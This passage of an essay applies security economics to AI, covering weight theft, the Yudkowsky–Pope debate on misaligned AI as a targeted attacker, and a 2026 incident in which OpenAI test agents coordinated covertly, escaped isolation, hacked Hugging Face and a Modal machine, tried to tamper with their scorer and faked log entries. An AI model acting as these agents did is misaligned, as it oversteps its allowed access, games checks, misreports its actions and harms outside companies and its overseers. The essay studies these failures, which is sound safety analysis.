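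This makes theft less attractive. Say that a model is worth V to a rival, and that distillation gives him a share s of that value. Stealing the weights as well is worth the attempt only if it costs less than

p × (1 − s) × V

where p is his chance of success. If V is $200 million, p is one half and distillation gets him 60 percent of the value, he will pay at most $40 million to steal the weights. Without distillation he would pay up to $100 million. The weights need less protection against him, and protecting them achieves less, because he already has most of what he wanted.

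A developer that spends heavily on protecting its weights while letting anyone copy its answers may therefore have its priorities wrong. But if it stops distillation, the rival's limit goes back up to $100 million, and he may try to break in instead. Better defences against distillation might also slow down the open-weight developers who rely on it. Free models would then fall further behind, and stolen weights would keep their value for longer. How much these developers depend on distillation is unknown.

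Distillation also has limits. A rival can't question a model that the developer hasn't released. Nor should a rival be able to learn much about making weapons from a model whose filters block such answers, whereas a thief with the weights can remove the safeguards. Training a model on the answers also takes chips and engineers that most criminals and many governments don't have. So distillation weakens the case for protecting the weights of an ordinary commercial model from a commercial rival. It has much less effect on the case for protecting an unreleased model that speeds up research, or one that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

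Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy in early 2026, has other reasons to doubt that protecting model weights should come first. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the company's earlier policy led it to concentrate on protecting weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks the limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would help against all kinds of attack. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing development or restricting the use of models so severely that it would have much the same effect.

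He doesn't think Anthropic should do that alone. Anthropic gives a related reason in the policy, about competition rather than theft. It warns that developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace" if the responsible ones fell behind. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from recommendations for the whole industry that it won't commit to following alone.

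The weakest-developer problem makes going first even less appealing. If one company accepts years of delay to make its weights safe from states, a state that would take any frontier model can steal a competitor's instead, and the public is hardly better off. Clotfelter and Shavell thought this kind of precaution might be wasteful, because it mostly moves the crime. A rule that covered every frontier developer would avoid this, as the Dutch building rules did for locks. Forethought mentions that the American government could set such a standard or provide the security itself, and would have a motive to do so if it wanted to keep the weights from China. An American rule would still leave out developers in other countries, but that matters only if their models are good enough for the thief.

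## Is a misaligned AI system a targeted attacker?

A misaligned AI system would already be inside the developer's network, doing work the developer had given it, whereas a thief who wants a model's weights has to get in first. Being better protected than other developers helps against such a system only if it would break someone else's rules instead. Some researchers also doubt that it makes sense to treat a system in training as an attacker.

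### Searching for a goal finds the gaps in the rules

The best-known argument for treating a misaligned AI system as a targeted attacker comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue he wrote in 2017, a security professional called Coral explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so much harder to write than software that merely works.

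Suppose a program accepts a kilobyte of input at a time, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Only one input in 10²³⁰⁰ is then bad. Random testing wouldn't find one before the end of the universe, even at a billion inputs a second, but somebody who understands the program and is looking for a bad input may find one.

Amber concludes that the difficulty comes from having a clever enemy. Coral calls this almost right, but thinks the "optimization part" matters more than the "adversary part". Any process that selects strongly for a particular result can push a program into states its author never imagined, whether or not anyone means harm.

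An AI system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal is a process of this kind. *AI safety mindset*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, gives the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined that the programmers would control the signal and use it to teach the agent what to do. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by taking control of the signal from them. AIXI would then be working exactly as designed, and the programmers would be an obstacle to its goal.

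A system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal will also find ways the developer never meant to allow. If the developer's staff can correct the system, give it a low score or switch it off, some of the best ways to reach the goal involve influencing them.

In a later version of the argument, the system doesn't have to want anything. Suppose a developer trains a system to write software, rewarding it for good programs and penalising it for security flaws. The system becomes a better programmer than the people who check its work, and eventually it writes a program with a flaw they can't see. They give it full marks, so the training makes it more likely to write hidden flaws in future. No one has attacked the developer, whose mistake was to assume that the checkers would notice flaws.

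Yudkowsky's character Coral describes a programmer who encrypts a password file, hides the key, then encrypts the key as well, and ends up with seven keys in seven places. An intruder who can get the first two can probably get the rest. Lohn's layers of defence have the same weakness when they fail together. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't recommend adding more locks. It is better to store only a scrambled version of each password that the computer itself can't unscramble, so that reading the file reveals much less.

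For AI, the equivalent is to avoid building a system that looks for ways to hurt us, rather than building one and hoping it finds none. Arbital proposes asking whether a system would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, our safety depends on the limits of its knowledge and abilities.

### No other hiker, but many paths

Neither text mentions the bear or compares developers' security, but the rule for when an attacker leaves you alone applies here too. Less secure neighbours protect you only to the extent that the attacker would gain from attacking them instead. AIXI would gain nothing from another company's reward signal, so less secure neighbours wouldn't protect its developer. A system like this would be a targeted attacker that starts inside its developer's defences.

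It would also be persistent. Arbital complains that people who invent weak codes picture an adversary who looks at the scrambled text and gives up, when they should picture one who is "determined, cunning, intelligent, opportunistic" and won't stop until he has cracked it. "Opportunistic" here seems to refer to his methods rather than his choice of target, since he is set on this code but doesn't care how he breaks it.

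A misaligned system that takes the easiest shortcut would be opportunistic like Carl, Herley's spammer, except that Carl looks for the easiest people to rob and the system would look for the easiest way to get round the same few people. If they block one shortcut, it may move to the next. This is a kind of displacement, but the same people remain the target.

It also has an alternative that a burglar lacks, which is to do the work honestly. Suppose a task is worth one point. Let h be the system's chance of succeeding honestly, q its chance of succeeding by a trick, and k what the trick costs it, in points. It does better by cheating if

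q − k > h

If an AI system has an 80 percent chance of solving the task honestly, it has no reason to try a trick that works 30 percent of the time. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, even a trick with a 5 percent chance is worth trying, as long as it has little downside. The developer is therefore safer when honest work is likely to succeed, whatever other developers do. This assumes that the system acts as though it were maximising its score, which a trained system may not do.

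A misaligned system might also seek things that many people have. If it needed computers to run copies of itself, almost anybody's would do, and a careful company would get the usual protection from having careless neighbours. The developer wouldn't get that protection if the system also had to stop its overseers from switching it off. The same system can therefore be a targeted attacker to its developer and an opportunistic one to everyone else.

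### Pope's objection that nobody is on the other side

Quintin Pope, who researches how AI systems acquire their values, argued in 2023 that training such a system is unlike defending a computer network. He still put the chance of disaster at about 5 percent.

Pope's main reason is that training usually has no adversary. A security product that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training method that gives a system good values 99 percent of the time doesn't get worse like this, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, doesn't adapt to defeat it. Pope grants that a badly misaligned system would be an adversary once it existed, but before then it couldn't sabotage the work meant to prevent it.

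Pope accepts that some users try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but the chatbot isn't trying to trick itself. He also doesn't think a system has to withstand every conceivable trick. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make any decent person behave badly, but we don't conclude that everybody has bad values. People try to stay out of such situations, and he thinks developers can build systems that do the same.

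He also doubts that instincts from computer security apply well elsewhere. He argues that most fields do without them, and that more people would have them if they were widely useful. He finds machine learning so strange that he distrusts analogies from any other field, including rocket science. Raising a child is our only example of giving values to a powerful general intelligence, and he thinks a parent who treated it as a security problem would do it terribly.

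Pessimists often point out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people ended up wanting ice cream. Pope answers that people like ice cream because eating it was rewarding, so the lesson is to avoid rewarding an AI system for doing bad things. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use a learned reward function whose details they don't know.

Pope and Yudkowsky want the same thing, which is never to face a hostile system. They disagree about how hard that is to achieve.

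### How well the objection holds up

Pope is right that gradient descent doesn't plot against anyone, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require it to. In the hidden-flaws example, the training method fails without getting worse over time, because from the start it didn't cover flaws that the checkers couldn't see.

Pope's figure of 99 percent means that the method produces a system with good values 99 times out of 100. If a developer trains ten systems and the risks are independent, there is still about a 10 percent chance that at least one turns out badly. The developer also has to know that the figure is accurate. In a discussion below the Arbital article, a defender of its argument points out that an advanced system pursuing one goal may deliberately pretend to pursue another, in which case a test would count the worst failures as successes.

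Some other fields also use a security mindset. Arbital gives the example of NASA, which has no intelligent enemy when it writes software for a space probe. If its engineers found that the program would crash when seven planets lined up, they would fix it even if they never expected that to happen. People adopt this strictness when they have one chance to get something right and can't repair it afterwards.

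Parents can be more relaxed partly because a child starts out with human instincts, and because one badly brought-up child can do only limited damage. Pope could reply that language models pick up a good deal of human nature from human writing. That seems a fair point about what a model knows of human values, but a weaker one about whether it will act on them when something else has earned it a higher score.

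A critic in the Arbital discussion raises what may be a better objection, about cost. He thinks it is sensible to assume that a system built to maximise something may do so extremely well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive result of training might be a malicious superintelligence. Researchers have limited time, and nobody will use a safety method that makes AI a hundred times as expensive. He would look for practical methods first and worry about the exotic failures later, as he thinks early cryptographers should have done.

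That is reasonable if the exotic failures wait. In 2026, some of them turned up during ordinary testing.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and gave each a program to break into through a particular flaw. An agent had to bring back a hidden piece of data to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The test's makers didn't know that some of the tasks were impossible.

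Some agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, and mainly blames an unreleased research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

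OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

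Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had wanted to steal the answers, and Ajeya Cotra of METR believed this when she began investigating. But within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. They didn't think this would help them, because they had concluded from a published description of the test that the scorer would check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating.

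OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. They gave up an easy way to cheat because they thought it was blocked, and ended up breaking into another company. Similarly, a burglar might see a dummy alarm and go next door.

The investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and list each agent's apparent reasons for joining. The model listed several reasons for most of them.

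| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work, or they had divided it up | 25 |
| To restart the program they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

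Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The second row suggests that the first explanation wasn't entirely wrong, since 89 of the 100 were also interested in solutions or earlier attempts.

### Whether Hugging Face was a target

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they thought its private data might include records of other runs of the same test. A less secure company without such records wouldn't have been a substitute, so being safer than its neighbours could hardly have protected Hugging Face. RSA was in much the same position when hackers stole from it to get at the companies that used its security tokens.

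But the agents were interested in Hugging Face only as a means to an end. They were also trying to swap the program they had to break into for an easier one, interfere with the scorer, and alter the records of their own actions. One agent that directed much of this work hoped Hugging Face's computers might be involved in running the test. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it seems to have lost interest, although it may just have run out of time.

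The agents also broke into a computing environment that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack, mainly because it had better access to the internet. Another poorly protected machine would probably have worked as well, so this victim might have escaped if its neighbours had been easier to break into.

The middle view therefore fits these events quite well. The agents targeted the scorer but were opportunistic about how to get past it. They also weighed risks against benefits. One considered a riskier way of interfering with the scorer but dropped the idea after putting the chance that it would help at less than 5 percent and the chance that it would ruin its own task at perhaps more than 20 percent.

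The rule about honest work also fits, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, for which h was zero.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests. Such a breach needn't involve any misalignment. If somebody configures a test wrongly and leaves it connected to the internet, a model told to attack a practice network may attack a real company, thinking the company is part of the exercise. The company suffers just as much as it would from a deliberate attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway.

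More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board soon took part in the attack, but at least one called it malicious and refused. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked for the agent's name so that people could honour it.

Agents have also acted against instructions in other cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR had already documented 44 incidents in a report in May, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The incidents included agents escaping from test environments, making up results and trying to hide what they had done.

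### Bad habits or lasting goals

An agent that cheats on a test may have picked up a bad habit in training, or it may be pursuing a goal that will outlast the test. The cause affects how long it would remain a targeted attacker. If cheating is only a habit, the agent stops when there is no test to pass, but an agent with a lasting goal might keep working against its developer for months and behave well whenever it thinks somebody is watching.

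There is good evidence that the agents had a habit of exploiting loopholes. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. This is close to Pope's explanation of the taste for ice cream. Agents rewarded for finding loopholes will look for more of them, so we don't need to assume a hidden enemy to explain the behaviour. The report also suggests that his advice not to reward bad behaviour is hard to follow, even for a developer with strong reasons to try.

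*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* quotes OpenAI as listing causes that include reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend) and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks. Schneier thought persistence was one of the things that made targeted attackers so dangerous. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls persistence valuable but warns that it can amplify misalignment. Developers can't just train it away, because they want agents that don't give up on difficult jobs.

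The agents also made little effort to deceive people. About 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained faked entries, but the ones they noticed were small, obvious trials of a technique the agents wanted to use to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Some of what the agents did is harder to explain as each one's habit of chasing its own score. One agent with little time left passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer took over the project. Others knowingly risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn about the scorer. One hesitated to end its run early because it still had a large budget, until other agents persuaded it. Some of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had little to lose.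 But the projects outlasted the individual agents working on them.

Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within six months, the most capable agents could probably keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, then draw later models into it and weaken the systems meant to catch them. She acknowledges that the agents in July weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had wanted to fool human investigators.

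If Cotra is right, Pope's point about time no longer holds, because a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successor, even though it can't sabotage the training that produced it. Wijk and colleagues note a milder case, in which OpenAI's agents had been using forbidden message boards during training since May.

*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted". That is fair for the search for loopholes, which Yudkowsky described nine years earlier. It is less clear that the incident bears out predictions about systems with lasting goals of their own, because everything the investigators describe seems to have started from the aim of passing a test.

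The investigators couldn't have settled the question, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done anything worse. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* points out that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to about a week of a two-month episode. The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved.

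The investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said the model was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and called it "very credulous". Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the investigators as saying they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them. If the agents had a lasting goal and hid it well, the investigators might have missed it.

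### How much protection is enough

A developer can't judge its protection against its own models by comparing itself with other developers. Even if it contains its agents better than anyone else in the industry, they may still get out, and they won't switch to a less protected developer as an opportunistic attacker would. The developer has to judge its controls against what its agents can do and how hard they will try.

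Defending against present systems isn't hopeless. Agents have limited time and computing power, and they drop some ideas that look likely to use too much of either. OpenAI also had chances to stop them much earlier. According to The Next Web, OpenAI knew in late May that models under test were getting onto the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using a message board, and staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

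The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

A developer can also reduce the incentive to cheat. If a test gave a fifth of a point for correctly reporting that a task was impossible, a trick with less than a 20 percent chance of success would no longer be worth trying on such a task. But somebody would have to know which tasks were impossible, and the makers of this test didn't. If they gave the credit without checking, agents would learn to call difficult tasks impossible.

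An AI developer's main business is making its own possible attacker more capable, so controls that are adequate this year may not be adequate next year, even if the developer's other enemies stay the same. If each new model halves the effort needed to get past a given barrier, three new models reduce it to an eighth. The barriers also have to be independent of one another, as OpenAI notes in its technical report.

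Arbital doubts that barriers could ever be enough against a system far more intelligent than people. It distinguishes security that keeps out your little brother, security that keeps out major governments, and security that would keep a superintelligence from getting what it wants. It considers the last unobtainable, and adds that even if we had it, we would find it very hard to know that we did. It says barriers might still be worth having as a backup, but the first line of defence should be a system that doesn't want to hurt you.

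Aligning the system means making V, the value of a successful attack to the system, zero or less, so that it wouldn't attack even if attacking took no effort. This is the only kind of protection that doesn't weaken as the system becomes more capable, and Pope and Yudkowsky would both choose it. But while developers can roughly measure how much effort it takes to get past a barrier, they have no reliable way to measure a model's goals, and a model with the wrong goals might have reason to hide them. Until developers can reliably identify a model's goals, they need the barriers as well.

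Other people depend on those barriers too. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its agents, just as Sony's employees had no say in how the studio protected their emails. A company in Hugging Face's position can improve its own defences, but it may not know that somebody else's test has made it a target.
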